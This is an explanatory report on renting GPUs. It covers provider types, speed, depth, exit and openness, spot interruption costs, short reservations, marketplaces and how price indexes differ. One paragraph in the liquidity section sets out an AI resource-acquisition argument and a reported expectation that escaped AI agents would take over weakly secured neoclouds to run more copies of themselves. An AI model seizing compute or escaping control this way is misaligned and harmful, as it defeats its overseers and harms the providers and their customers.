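# Renting GPUs: how quickly money turns into computing power

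## What it means to rent a GPU, and what makes a market liquid

Renting a GPU means paying for time on a chip that someone else owns. GPUs, or graphics processing units, were first made to draw images on a screen. They carry out thousands of multiplications at once, and neural networks consist largely of multiplications, so most AI models came to be trained and run on them. Shanghai Metals Market, which publishes a price index for the Chinese market, describes the trade in *Launch of SMM GPU Cloud Compute Spot Price Index* (2026) as time-limited access to GPU hardware for a recurring fee, whatever the length of the contract. Sellers quote rents per GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour.

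People who have money but no chips or building to house them can get computing power (compute) by renting it. How much they get and how soon depends on the market, which is short of supply in December 2026.

### From one chip to a cluster

Most published rental prices are for the H100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia announced in 2022 and has since followed with the H200, B200 and B300. Nvidia offers the main version of the H100 in servers of four or eight GPUs. One such server, usually with eight, is called a node. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), a guide for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, treated a whole node as the smallest unit that a provider would rent out. This is no longer always true, as *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (IntuitionLabs, 2025), in list prices checked on 10 October 2026, includes single H100s at Amazon and at Lambda, a specialist GPU cloud.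 Lambda charges slightly more per GPU for one than for eight.

A cluster is a set of nodes that share a fast network and can work on one job. The network matters because GPUs training a model together must keep exchanging results, and they tend to send them all at once, so one slow connection delays the rest. Inside a node, H100s exchange data at up to 900 gigabytes a second. Between nodes, a typical cluster in 2024 gave each GPU a 400-gigabit connection, which is many times slower and still expensive to build. A thousand GPUs spread across a hundred places therefore can't replace a cluster of a thousand, at least for training a large model.

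Most of the clusters that specialist clouds were building in 2024 had 2,048 GPUs or fewer. Patel and Nishball estimated that a cluster of 1,024 H100s in 128 nodes would cost $283,000 per node after careful cost-cutting, or about $36 million in total, excluding storage. At $2.90 per GPU-hour, a customer could rent that cluster for a day for about $71,000.

### Who rents them out, and what the renter receives

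The largest general cloud companies, or hyperscalers, include Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, as well as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu in China. They raise capital more cheaply than other GPU rental companies but charge much more. Patel and Nishball attribute this to customers already keeping their data and software with them. Neoclouds do little besides rent out GPUs. CoreWeave was by far the biggest in 2024, followed by Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda, then a couple of dozen small firms, most of which had fewer than 10,000 GPUs or had yet to install any. Marketplaces such as Vast.ai and SF Compute connect many GPU owners with many renters. A pure marketplace owns no GPUs and earns its money by taking a cut of the rent, though renters often cannot see how large that cut is.

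The same company can both provide and rent GPUs. Microsoft, which has its own data centres, was spending about $200 million a month on neocloud GPUs in 2024. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* that some renters were dividing up their clusters and subletting the parts.

The number of sellers overstates the choice on offer. For *ClusterMAX 3.0*, SemiAnalysis's rating of GPU clouds, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) tracked 323 providers in September 2026, up from 124 two years earlier. They reviewed 77 of these and rated only 19 bronze or better. They also wrote that GPU supply "has gone to zero", which exaggerates, since rentals still take place, but fits their colleagues' experience in the spring. SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps AI companies find GPUs to rent, so it sees deals that outsiders do not, but it also has a commercial interest in the subject.

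The renter uses the machine remotely. The provider issues login details, and the renter opens a terminal on the node over the internet, copies in data and programs, runs them and copies out the results. The machine stays in the provider's building, where the provider supplies electricity and cooling, replaces broken parts and can switch the machine off. Some renters get the bare machine, while others get a virtual machine, a software layer that behaves like a separate computer and that the provider can restart on a spare node when the hardware fails. On a cluster, most customers also expect a scheduler, the program that divides jobs among the nodes. Patel and Nishball estimate that 70% of neocloud users wanted a scheduler called Slurm working from the start, and that a customer who had to install it alone would pay for a day or two of idle GPUs.

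Several customers often share one cluster, and the provider has to isolate them from one another. In their own tests, however, Patel and Nishball found neoclouds where one customer could see another's nodes on the internal network.

### Four tests of liquidity

In finance, an asset is liquid if people can buy or sell it quickly, in quantity and at little cost beyond its price. *Measuring Liquidity in Financial Markets*, a 2002 International Monetary Fund working paper by Lybek and Sarr, separates five aspects of liquidity: tightness (the cost of trading), immediacy, depth, breadth and resiliency. It adds that no single measure is correct in theory or accepted by everyone, so an analyst has to look at several. GPU liquidity also needs several measures. Here, a GPU market is liquid to the extent that buyers can turn money into compute, and undo the commitment, quickly, in quantity and at little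 extra cost. The four tests are speed, depth, exit and openness.

**Speed** is the time from payment to a running machine. Massed Compute, in *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand*, advertises about 90 seconds for a GPU rented by the hour and one to three days for a whole physical server. These are the seller's own figures, and they can apply only when a machine is free. When SemiAnalysis surveyed the market in spring 2026, new clusters of Blackwell chips (the generation of the B200 and B300) had lead times running into June and July, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

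**Depth** is the quantity that a buyer can rent at once before the price rises or supply runs out. On a stock exchange, a large order pushes the price up step by step. On-demand GPUs are rented at a listed price with no commitment, and SemiAnalysis explains that providers mostly keep that price fixed for long periods while the share of GPUs in use goes up and down. A buyer may therefore see the same price until there is nothing left to rent. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in spring 2026, a small order of eight nodes, half the providers it asked had none.

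**Exit** is the cost of stopping or reselling. An on-demand renter switches the machine off and stops paying, though there may be a one-hour minimum. A renter with a two-year contract owes the rest of the rent and can recover it only by finding someone to take over the GPUs, if the contract allows that. Unlike oil or gold, a GPU-hour can't be stored, and its value is gone once the chip has stood idle for that hour, Yang Chen (2026) writes in *CME to Launch GPU Compute Futures on October 5*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

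Customers who are free to stop renting may still hold on to their GPUs. In the spring shortage, customers with on-demand GPUs would not give them up even after prices rose, likely because they doubted they could get them again. This left fewer GPUs for everyone else, so easy exit and market depth can conflict.

**Openness** is about who may buy. Lybek and Sarr's five aspects don't include it, but GPUs need a separate test for it because a seller can turn away a customer who has the money. Some barriers are commercial. A few venture capital firms have set up clusters of 512 or about 1,000 GPUs and rent them for short periods, on generous terms, to companies they invest in. Some large neoclouds had stopped selling single nodes by April 2026, which shut out small customers. Other barriers are rules about the customer: caps on how many GPUs one account may run, identity checks and export controls.

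All four results can change quickly. The World Economic Forum's *How resilient is market liquidity?* (2016) warns that low liquidity is also likely to be fragile and can disappear after a shock. The article is about bonds, and GPU rental has no dealers who stand ready to buy and sell, so the comparison is loose. Still, GPU providers were competing to fill idle machines in mid-2025 and had almost nothing to offer by March 2026.

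The question also comes up in AI safety. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently capable AI system would seek resources whatever its goal, because resources help with nearly any goal. Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) as part of a wider thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones. The argument treats money and compute as largely interchangeable, because a system that obtained money could use it to run more copies of itself. Rental currently makes that exchange possible, and a failure on any of the four tests would slow or block it. In a post that Nanos and colleagues reproduce, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever expected that the next AI agents to escape control would instead try to take over a neocloud, whose security is often weak, to run more copies. Agents that stole compute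 this way would not have to pay for it or pass customer checks.

### From dollars to operations

How much computation does a dollar buy? The usual unit is the operation, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The sum has three inputs:

operations per dollar = (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600 seconds) ÷ price per GPU-hour

Nvidia lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. The company notes that this figure applies only to calculations in which half of certain numbers are zeros, arranged in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them. Ordinary training does not meet this condition, so its peak is half as high, about 10^15 operations a second.

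No real job runs at peak speed for long, because the GPU spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other GPUs. If it averages 40% of peak, one GPU-hour yields 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600, or about 1.4 × 10^18 operations.

This estimate uses a rental price of $2.90 per H100-hour. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put completed neocloud rentals at $2.74 and the median advertised on-demand rate at $3.53. The $2.90 figure is therefore closer to what customers paid than to what sellers asked. Dividing operations per hour by this price gives about 5 × 10^17 operations per dollar. Changing one assumption at a time moves the result as follows.

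| Assumption changed | Operations per dollar |
|---|---|
| None ($2.90 an hour, 40% of peak, 16-bit numbers) | 5.0 × 10^17 |
| Price of $2.69 (Runpod's Community Cloud, in IntuitionLabs) | 5.4 × 10^17 |
| Price of $3.53 (median advertised rate, in EconoTimes) | 4.1 × 10^17 |
| Price of $12.29 (Microsoft Azure's eight-GPU node, in IntuitionLabs) | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| 20% of peak | 2.5 × 10^17 |
| 8-bit numbers | 9.9 × 10^17 |

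The choice of provider affects the result most. Microsoft's list price is more than four times that of the neocloud Runpod for nominally the same chip. A buyer can avoid much of that difference by switching to a cheaper provider, if one has GPUs free. Using 8-bit numbers doubles peak throughput, but it helps only if the model tolerates the loss of precision.

The share of peak is harder to judge before paying, because it depends partly on the renter's own program and partly on how well the provider has set up the machines. Patel and Nishball found that leaving out two pieces of networking software cut each GPU's connection speed from 391 gigabits a second to 80. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025), in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, timed simple tasks at dozens of providers. Installing PyTorch, a standard AI programming library, took about 3 seconds at the best provider and 41 at a low-rated one. The delay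 itself is trivial, but they expect a provider that fails such tests to fail at a training job lasting weeks. They count price as one of ten criteria for choosing a GPU cloud and reject the view that GPU-hours have become a commodity.

The formula also leaves out some costs. SemiAnalysis adds storage, networking and support to the rent, along with the time customers lose to breakdowns, debugging and setup. Setup takes up a larger share of a short rental. Someone who rents a cluster for a week and spends the first two days getting it to work loses 29% of the compute, but on a one-year contract the same two days would hardly matter.

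At 5 × 10^17 operations per dollar, $1 million buys about 345,000 GPU-hours, or 5 × 10^23 operations. A single eight-GPU node would take nearly five years to do that much work. A cluster of 1,024 GPUs would take two weeks, if the job ran equally well on both and the buyer could find that many GPUs to rent.

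## The ways to rent: on-demand, spot, short reservations and marketplaces

How much computing power $1 million buys also depends on how the buyer rents. Someone who needs GPUs for less than about three months can rent them on-demand, as spot capacity, in a short reservation or through a marketplace. The choice largely determines who bears the risk when supply and demand don't match. On-demand renters may find nothing available, and spot renters may lose a machine in the middle of a job. Renters with a reservation avoid both problems but usually pay for the whole period even if they finish early.

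SemiAnalysis wrote in April 2026 that contracts of three months or more make up most of the GPU rental market by value. Many providers offer shorter rentals only on the GPUs those contracts leave unused, although Lambda and Runpod have built a business on flexible rental.

### On-demand

To rent on-demand, a customer opens an account, enters payment details, chooses a region and a machine, and starts it from a web page or with a typed command. Charges continue until the customer shuts the machine down.

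The listed price seldom moves with demand. Suppose a provider has 1,000 H100s at $3 an hour each and customers are using 700 of them. The price stays at $3 as demand rises to 900 and then to 1,000, at which point the next customer gets an error message instead of a machine. The provider raises the price only once it believes its GPUs would stay busy at a higher one, and cuts it when too many stand idle. SemiAnalysis explains that this is why a neocloud's on-demand prices stay flat for a long time and then jump. Anyone who follows only list prices will notice a shortage late.

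The fixed price makes costs predictable, and the provider normally doesn't interrupt a running machine except for maintenance. Google gives an hour's warning before it stops an ordinary GPU machine for maintenance, according to Google Cloud's *Spot VMs*.

The main weakness of on-demand rental is that a renter may not be able to get a machine, or get it back after shutting it down. Once a machine is shut down, its GPUs return to the common pool, and the provider does not owe the renter another. The provider partly controls how much the pool holds. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that the company reserves some capacity for on-demand customers even though it has largely sold out of large commitments through 2027. Engineers discussing his remarks still had trouble getting ordinary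 machines on-demand.

On-demand rental suits work that arrives irregularly and can't wait. LlamaIndex, which builds models for reading documents, owns no GPU cluster, and its customers send documents in bursts. About three-quarters of its computing is inference (running finished models), and the rest is training. If it rented a fixed number of GPUs, some would sit idle between bursts, and there might be too few during them. Stevens (2026) reports in *Neocloud demand shifts as AI startups prioritize burst capacity* that guaranteed capacity matters more to the company than owning hardware, but an ordinary on-demand rental doesn't guarantee capacity until the machine is running.

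### Spot

Spot machines are capacity that a provider doesn't currently need. They start in much the same way as on-demand machines, use the same hardware and usually cost less, but the provider can take them back at any time. Google advertises discounts of up to 91% from the on-demand price, but that is the maximum across many types of machine, so it isn't a good guide to the usual discount on a GPU. Google also excludes spot machines from its service guarantee.

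Amazon's cloud division, AWS, usually interrupts a spot machine because it wants the capacity for something else. It may also do so for maintenance, or because the spot price has risen above the renter's maximum, which by default is the on-demand price. Microsoft's Azure cloud works similarly. Its renters can switch off evictions based on price and pay the current spot price, up to the standard rate, but they can still lose the machine when Azure needs the capacity.

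Spot renters get little warning of an interruption. Amazon gives two minutes' notice on a best-effort basis, according to AWS's *Spot Instance interruption notices*, and recommends that the renter's software check for a notice every five seconds. Renters who choose hibernation get no time to prepare, because hibernation begins as soon as the notice arrives. Google's cloud by default gives no separate notice, only a shutdown period of up to 30 seconds. Renters can instead choose 120 seconds' notice, an option Google still labels a preview. Azure also gives up to 30 seconds' notice on a best-effort basis, but according to Microsoft's *Use Azure Spot Virtual Machines*, renters must opt in to receive the alert inside the machine.

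An interruption can also destroy data. On Amazon's cloud, data on the machine's own temporary drives is lost, so AWS's *Prepare for Spot Instance interruptions* advises copying anything important elsewhere. By default, Google and Azure keep the renter's permanent disks and continue charging for them. Azure does not restart an evicted machine when the price falls again, and a renter who tries to restart one may find no capacity available.

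Outsiders can't easily tell how often interruptions happen. Google says the probability is generally low but varies by day and place, and it doesn't let renters see why a particular interruption occurred. Microsoft, by contrast, publishes an hourly eviction rate for each machine type and region, based on the previous seven days. In Microsoft's example, a renter has a 10% chance of losing the machine within the next hour. If that rate held, the machine would have about an 8% chance of lasting a full day.

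### What interruptions cost

When a machine becomes unavailable in the middle of a training run, the renter loses all work since the last checkpoint, a copy of the model and its training state saved to permanent storage. Saving checkpoints more often takes more time but leaves less work to repeat after each interruption.

Suppose that a save takes 2 minutes and a restart takes 10, and that interruptions come every 4 hours (240 minutes) on average. If the program saves after every T minutes of work, then roughly

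share of time lost = 2/T + T/(2 × 240) + 10/240

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the time spent repeating lost work. An interruption comes on average halfway between two saves, so it destroys T/2 minutes of progress. The last term is the restart time, which doesn't depend on when the renter saves. The total is lowest when saving and repeating work take equal time, which gives T = √(2 × 2 × 240), or about 31 minutes. John Young published this rule in 1974 for computers that broke down.

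If the renter saves every 31 minutes, about 6.5% of the time goes to saving, 6.5% to repeated work and 4% to restarts, for a total loss of 17%. If the spot price is half the on-demand price, an hour of useful work costs 0.5 ÷ 0.83, or about 60% of the on-demand rate. The exact interval matters little, since saving once an hour would raise the loss to 20% and the cost to about 63%.

The frequency of interruptions matters more, as the same formula shows when the other assumptions stay fixed.

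| Average time between interruptions | Best saving interval | Time lost | Cost of useful work at half price (on-demand = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 76 minutes | 6% | 53% |
| 8 hours | 44 minutes | 11% | 56% |
| 4 hours | 31 minutes | 17% | 60% |
| 2 hours | 22 minutes | 27% | 68% |

A half-price GPU stops saving money once the renter loses half the rented time to interruptions. By the formula, that happens when interruptions come every 48 minutes, but the formula overstates the loss when they are this frequent. A fuller calculation with randomly timed interruptions gives about 32 minutes.

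Spot can also lose its advantage when its price rises. With interruptions every four hours, spot is cheaper only while its price stays below 83% of the on-demand price. Providers offer the discount because they have idle machines, and in a shortage they have few. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis heard of customers competing to pay $14 per GPU-hour for spot B200s at Amazon. In August, a reserved B200, which Amazon would not reclaim during the reservation, cost $12.36 per GPU-hour, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*.

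A long enough warning reduces the loss considerably. If the program could always save after the notice arrived, it would need no regular saves, and each interruption would waste only 12 minutes, or 5% of the time. Useful work would then cost about 53% of the on-demand rate. In this example, Amazon's two-minute notice would be just long enough, with no margin if it came late, and the usual 30 seconds at Google and Azure would be too short. Amazon also sends an earlier signal when a machine's risk of interruption rises, giving the program a chance to save in advance, but few renters would want to rely on either warning alone.

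The calculation assumes that a replacement machine is available immediately. If it isn't, the renter pays nothing for GPUs while waiting, so the job costs little more but finishes later. This makes spot a poor choice for work with a deadline.

Spot capacity is also a poor choice for large training runs. When eight nodes train one model together, losing any of them normally stops the whole job. If each node goes down every four hours on average, independently of the others, the job stops about every half-hour, and the interruptions cancel out the half-price discount. The job stops less often if the provider tends to take back several nodes at once. Eight separate jobs, one on each node, would each lose only 17% of their time.

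### Short reservations

A renter who needs a cluster for a known period can book it in advance. Amazon sells such bookings as Capacity Blocks, described in AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*. The buyer specifies the type and number of machines, the length of the booking, the earliest start and the latest end. Amazon then shows an available block with its dates and price, and the buyer pays in full up front. A block can last from 1 to 14 days, or a whole number of weeks up to 182 days. It can start between 30 minutes and eight weeks from the time of booking.

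Amazon can review its prices between bookings. InfoQ (2026) reported that after a price rise in January 2026, Amazon scheduled another review for April. It also planned to update its August rates in October. Buyers pay the rate in force on the day they book, even if the block starts after a price change. A customer who expects prices to rise can therefore lock in today's price for a job two months away.

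The main drawback is that customers cannot cancel, move or split a block, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*. At the August 2026 US rate of $5.19 per GPU-hour, 64 H100s for a week cost about $55,800. If the job finished after four days, the customer would get no refund, and each GPU-hour used would have cost $9.08. Customers also lose the last half-hour of the block, when Amazon clears the machines for the next customer. That is 2% of a one-day booking and 0.3% of a week-long one.

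Google has two alternatives, calendar mode and flex-start. Calendar mode lets customers book GPUs for 1 to 90 days, starting at least 87 hours after the request. Google Cloud's *About future reservation requests in calendar mode* says the company approves or rejects a request within a minute, so the review doesn't explain the long lead time. Flex-start works more like a queue. Google starts the requested machines when it has enough free GPUs and leaves them running for up to seven days. A request for a single machine expires after two hours at most, but Google keeps trying to fill a request for a managed group of machines until it succeeds or the customer cancels. The customer can also ask for the whole group to start at once, which is useful for a training job that can't begin with half its nodes.

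The table compares these terms. The Google prices come from Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* as of September 2026, and Google planned to change them in November.

| | Amazon Capacity Blocks | Google calendar mode | Google flex-start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest start | 30 minutes | 87 hours | When GPUs become free |
| Length | 1 to 182 days | 1 to 90 days | Up to 7 days |
| Price that applies | Rate on day of booking | Rate while running | Rate while running |
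| Payment | In advance | From the start date, for the whole period | For time used |
| Cancelling | Not possible | More than 30 days before the start, or within 24 hours of approval if the start is at least 4 days away | At any time |
| H100 price per GPU-hour | $5.19 (US, August 2026) | $5.20 (September 2026) | $4.79 (September 2026) |

Google charged 9% more for an H100 booked for a definite date than for one from the queue, and 40% more for an H200 or B200. A customer whose job can start at any time in the next few days can save a good deal by waiting, provided the job fits into seven days or can save its progress and queue again. With both Google products, a rate change during the rental affects the bill, which is a risk Capacity Blocks do not carry.

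Lambda rents clusters by the week under the name 1-Click Clusters. Lambda says the customer logs in, enters the number of weeks and picks a type of cluster. In October 2026 customers could choose H100s or B200s, in clusters of 16 or more GPUs joined by InfiniBand, a fast network made for this kind of work. When it launched the product, Lambda argued that few teams need hundreds of GPUs all year, and that many want them for a few weeks to run one large experiment, then need a few weeks to study the results. A reserved cluster may still need setup before it is ready for work. When Nanos and colleagues tested Lambda for their 2025 rating, a Lambda engineer had to set up the software that distributes jobs across the nodes.

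Short reservations suit training runs of predictable length. They can also let customers rent GPUs beyond their ordinary quotas, since neither Amazon nor Google counts the reserved GPUs against those quotas.

### Marketplaces

A marketplace lets renters deal with many owners, or with one another. SF Compute runs the closest thing to a commodity exchange. Each order on its public order book gives the number of nodes, the type of machine, exact start and end times, and the highest price the buyer will pay or the lowest the seller will accept. SF Compute matches buyers and sellers continuously and anonymously. A buy order goes through at once if someone is offering the time at that price. Otherwise SF Compute cancels it, unless the buyer has chosen to leave it standing. When GPUs are scarce, a customer who needs them urgently can therefore offer more, whereas in on-demand rental the stock runs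 out.

Ordinary orders on SF Compute are guaranteed, but a buyer can also place a "callable" order for time they may later lose, much as with spot rentals.

The more unusual feature is that customers can resell time they don't need. Someone who has bought a week and finishes in four days can offer the remaining three for sale, and receives account credit if a buyer appears. SF Compute reports that its customers recover 25% of their spending this way on average, and presents this as a discount from $4.50 to $3.375 per GPU-hour. But $3.375 is the net cost per hour bought, including the hours resold. A customer who resells a quarter of the time at the original price still pays $4.50 for each hour used. Without resale, the same customer would have paid $6 per hour used, so the 25% saving is only relative to letting the extra time go to waste.

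Resale also depends on finding a buyer who wants the same type of machine for the same period, and SF Compute tells sellers to check the bids for that exact combination. In effect, eight H100s next Tuesday and eight H200s next month trade in separate small markets, and either may have no buyers. If prices have fallen since the purchase, the seller would have to accept less than the original price.

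Vast.ai is more like a classified advertising site. Owners list their machines at prices they choose, and renters search the listings by chip, price, location and past reliability. For interruptible rentals, renters bid for a machine, and a higher bid pauses the lower bidder's job. Runpod is partly a marketplace and partly a conventional provider. It rents out machines in professional data centres, while its Community Cloud offers machines owned by outside hosts.

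These listings are often cheap and require little commitment, but quality varies with the owner, and the renter's data and models sit on hardware that a stranger controls. Sharing a machine adds to the risk. In *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) strongly advised against separating customers on the same physical machine only with containers, a light form of software separation. Researchers were finding new ways to break out of containers nearly every month, and a successful attacker might reach another customer's models. The warning applies to any provider that shares machines this way, including conventional on-demand clouds.

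### Why 64 scattered GPUs are not a 64-GPU cluster

A buyer could rent 64 H100s one at a time from different owners for less than the price of a cluster, but would waste most of that money if they used the GPUs to train one model.

The simplest way to share a training run is to give every GPU a copy of the model and its own part of the data. Each GPU works out how the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, should change. Before the next step, all 64 GPUs must average their results so that the copies stay identical. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a piece of text), so a model with 3 billion parameters that processes 4 million tokens per step needs 7.2 × 10^16 operations for each step. At 40% of peak speed, 64 H100s finish the calculation in 2.8 seconds.

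Then the GPUs have to exchange their results. With 16-bit numbers, each set of results is 6 gigabytes, and the usual method of averaging requires each GPU to send about twice that. This takes a quarter of a second over a cluster's 400-gigabit connections. Over a 1-gigabit internet connection it takes 96 seconds, so the whole step lasts about 99 seconds. A single H100 would take 180 seconds, so the renter would be paying for 64 GPUs and getting the work of fewer than two. Even with 10-gigabit connections, the GPUs would spend more than three-quarters of their time waiting.

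Larger models depend on the network even more. Training usually takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so an H100 with 80 gigabytes has room for at most 5 billion parameters. Beyond that, the renter has to split the model itself among several GPUs, which may then have to exchange data many times within each step. Inference can also need more memory than one GPU has. SemiAnalysis notes that some large models run best on systems that link 72 GPUs as tightly as the eight in an ordinary node.

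To reduce this traffic, Google DeepMind researchers in *DiLoCo* (2023) had each group of GPUs train separately for many steps before combining the results. This matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication. The same reduction would cut the average exchange in the example above to about 0.2 seconds per step. But each site would still need enough memory for the whole model, and the renter couldn't use standard software and would have to manage dozens of machines of uneven speed and reliability.

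Even when every machine comes from one provider, the machines may be far apart in a data centre. Amazon automatically places the nodes of a Capacity Block close together on a fast network, and Google Cloud's calendar mode requires close placement for GPUs. With flex-start, Google only tries to place machines close together, and it advises customers who need nearby machines to set a placement rule.

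Many jobs don't need the fast network. A team can test 64 versions of a small model on 64 separate GPUs, or adapt an existing model on a single node. Processing a large archive of documents also divides easily, since no machine has to wait for another's results. The same is true of running many copies of a finished model, as long as each copy fits on one machine. For such work, 64 scattered GPUs are worth about as much as 64 in a cluster, so a renter can use whichever source is cheapest that day.

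## What a quoted price per GPU-hour measures

List prices for an hour on an H100 ranged from $1.99 to $12.29 in the data IntuitionLabs collected in October 2026. Part of that sixfold gap comes from differences in the hardware and the seller. But even figures meant to describe the whole market disagree, because some measure asking prices and others measure what customers pay, and they often cover different kinds of rental.

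### What lies behind the range

The $1.99 offer on Runpod's Community Cloud was for the PCIe version of the H100, a slower card that fits an ordinary server. Most clusters use the SXM version, which sits in nodes with fast links between the GPUs. On Runpod's more expensive Secure Cloud, the PCIe version cost about $2.89 in mid-October and the SXM version $3.99, according to Spheron, a competing GPU cloud. A customer could therefore pay Runpod twice as much for one H100 as for another.

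The $12.29 is Microsoft's on-demand list price for an eight-GPU node in its East US region, divided by eight. Spheron found the same price in July. It is high even for a hyperscaler, since Amazon charged about $6.88 per GPU-hour for an eight-GPU node in October.

Prices also go out of date, so a comparison that mixes summer and autumn prices partly reflects when each price was recorded. Nebius raised its on-demand H100 rate from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October. Amazon's Capacity Blocks cost $5.19 per H100-hour in August and $5.97 when IntuitionLabs checked in October.

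### Asking prices and paid prices

A list price is what a provider advertises to anyone who rents without negotiating, while a transaction price is what a customer paid. Outsiders seldom see transaction prices for large rentals because buyers and sellers negotiate them privately. SemiAnalysis warns that customers may not be paying list prices, and that providers often change them only after contract prices have moved.

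Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?* (2026) gives a rare comparison of listed and privately negotiated prices. In April 2026, B200s averaged $3.82 per GPU-hour in negotiated deals against a listed $5.24, a discount of 27%. B300s averaged $4.03 against a listed $5.20, a discount of 22%. Compute Desk sells this kind of data, so it has an interest in showing that list prices mislead. Its figures come from larger deals, so someone renting a single node shouldn't expect the same discount.

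Spot discounts can be small. In late October, Spheron charged $2.20 an hour for a spot H100 and $2.64 for an on-demand one, a 17% discount that frequent interruptions could cancel out.

Contract prices are usually lower too, but a customer who needs GPUs for a week has to pay for the whole year to get the one-year rate. The price history published alongside SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists H100s at $2.20 to $3.00 per GPU-hour on-demand in January 2026 and $1.50 to $2.05 on a one-year contract. By March the middle of the one-year range had reached $2.35. At that rate, 64 GPUs cost $1.3 million for the year, and the customer typically pays a quarter of that in advance.

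A longer commitment doesn't always bring a lower price. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in April 2026 the data firm Silicon Data found some companies were paying more than the current on-demand rate to secure GPUs for future use.

### How the indexes are built

An index condenses many prices into one number, so its maker has to decide which prices to count, how much weight to give each one and what to do with extreme values. "Spot" in an index often has its commodity-market meaning, a price for immediate use, and doesn't imply that the provider can interrupt the rental.

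Silicon Data publishes daily indexes for several GPUs. Silicon Data (2025) said that its H100 index, launched in May 2025, drew on 3.5 million price points from rental platforms and adjusted for differences between H100 configurations. An unofficial guide, *Silicon Data GPU Rental Index*, describes the data as listings from clouds, brokers and marketplaces, with outliers removed. Silicon Data tracks neoclouds and hyperscalers separately. In mid-2026 its H100 figures were about $2.60 for neoclouds and $7.40 for hyperscalers, so an average of the two would not have reflected prices in either group. An index built from listings can miss private discounts, and it can stay level even when none of the listed machines are available.

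**Ornn** counts only completed rentals. Ornn's *The Financial Infrastructure for the AI Economy* contrasts its "real trades" with scraped offers, surveys and estimates. This excludes prices that nobody pays, but Ornn can count only the trades it learns of. *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (Chowdhry, 2026) describes the index as following prices for immediate rental, which leaves out most of the contract market. Any average of transactions also depends on which deals happened to close, and Compute Desk found that its own averages could swing between periods for this reason.

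**SemiAnalysis** has two measures, one of which is an index of one-year H100 contract prices. Each month it surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers and reports the middle half of prices, from the 25th to the 75th percentile. It checks the answers against actual transactions, including a few it arranged itself. The single figure it quotes matches the midpoint of that range. The survey covers a part of the market that listings miss, but it comes out only once a month and doesn't give the price of a short rental.

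SemiAnalysis's other measure is an hourly composite. It averages at most one price per provider each hour, giving hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces. SemiAnalysis excludes implausible jumps and, for a limited time, reuses a provider's last price when a new one is missing. For the H100 alone, it also blends in the contract survey. It doesn't publish the weights. The H100 composite was about $2.80 in early 2026, far below the usual hyperscaler list price, so the hyperscaler prices in it are probably not ordinary on-demand rates.

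A **median of public listings** is simpler. The compiler sorts the advertised rates and takes the middle one, so a firm with 50 GPUs can count as much as one with 50,000. The result depends heavily on which providers are included. Thunder Compute, another GPU cloud, found a median of $4.20 across 16 providers in a guide with data up to November 2026. That is 19% above the $3.53 median from mid-October, which came from 36 listings by 34 providers. Some of the difference may be a real price rise, but the samples differ too much to tell.

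Most index makers keep their exact rules private. CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft from July, sets out its rules in full. The index would use on-demand prices from 15 named providers, including Runpod, Vast.ai, Lambda and Nebius, and exclude hyperscalers. Every listing would count equally, but no provider could account for more than 25% of the total weight.

That cap can matter a great deal. Suppose a marketplace has 60 listings at $2.50 and five other providers have eight each at $4.00. A plain average of the 100 listings is $3.10. With the marketplace held to 25% of the weight, the index is

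0.25 × $2.50 + 0.75 × $4.00 = $3.63

The prices are the same, but the rule has raised the result by 17%.

The draft also screens out suspect data by dropping any provider whose average price moves by more than 33% between hourly calculations or differs from the median by more than 60%. It readmits the provider once the difference is within 30%. This removes typing errors, but it would also exclude a provider that really raised its prices by 40% overnight, until the others began to catch up. The draft has no rule for checking that a listed GPU is available to rent.

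### When the indexes disagree

In mid-October 2026, an index of completed neocloud rentals put the H100 at $2.74, 22% below the $3.53 median of advertised rates. EconoTimes cautions against comparing the two directly. The index gives larger rentals more influence, while the median comes from a list in which nearly every provider appears once, so a gap can arise even without negotiated discounts. Suppose nine small providers charge $3.50 and a tenth, which does most of the business, charges $2.70. If every customer pays the list price, the median is $3.50 but the average weighted by volume is close to $2.70.

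Two indexes can also reach nearly the same price after moving very differently. In late May 2026, Silicon Data's H100 index stood at $2.64 after a slow rise, while Ornn's stood at $2.63 after climbing to about $3.20 and falling sharply. The unofficial guide suggests that the more volatile index covers a narrower part of the market. That is possible, but the guide favours Silicon Data throughout and doesn't test the idea. Prices paid may really have risen and fallen while listed prices, which providers change infrequently, barely moved. The similar end points don't show which explanation is right. The question has practical importance because exchanges planned futures contracts on both indexes.

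Two measures based on transactions can also differ. Ornn's B200 index reached $4.95 in late April 2026, up from $2.31 in early March, according to the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz. Compute Desk's average for April was $3.82. The average would be lower than the late-April figure if prices rose quickly during the month, and large negotiated deals may also have been cheaper. Compute Desk concludes from the spread in its own data that buyers don't know what others have paid, and that more deals won't produce a clear price unless the market also adopts standard terms and shares its transaction data.

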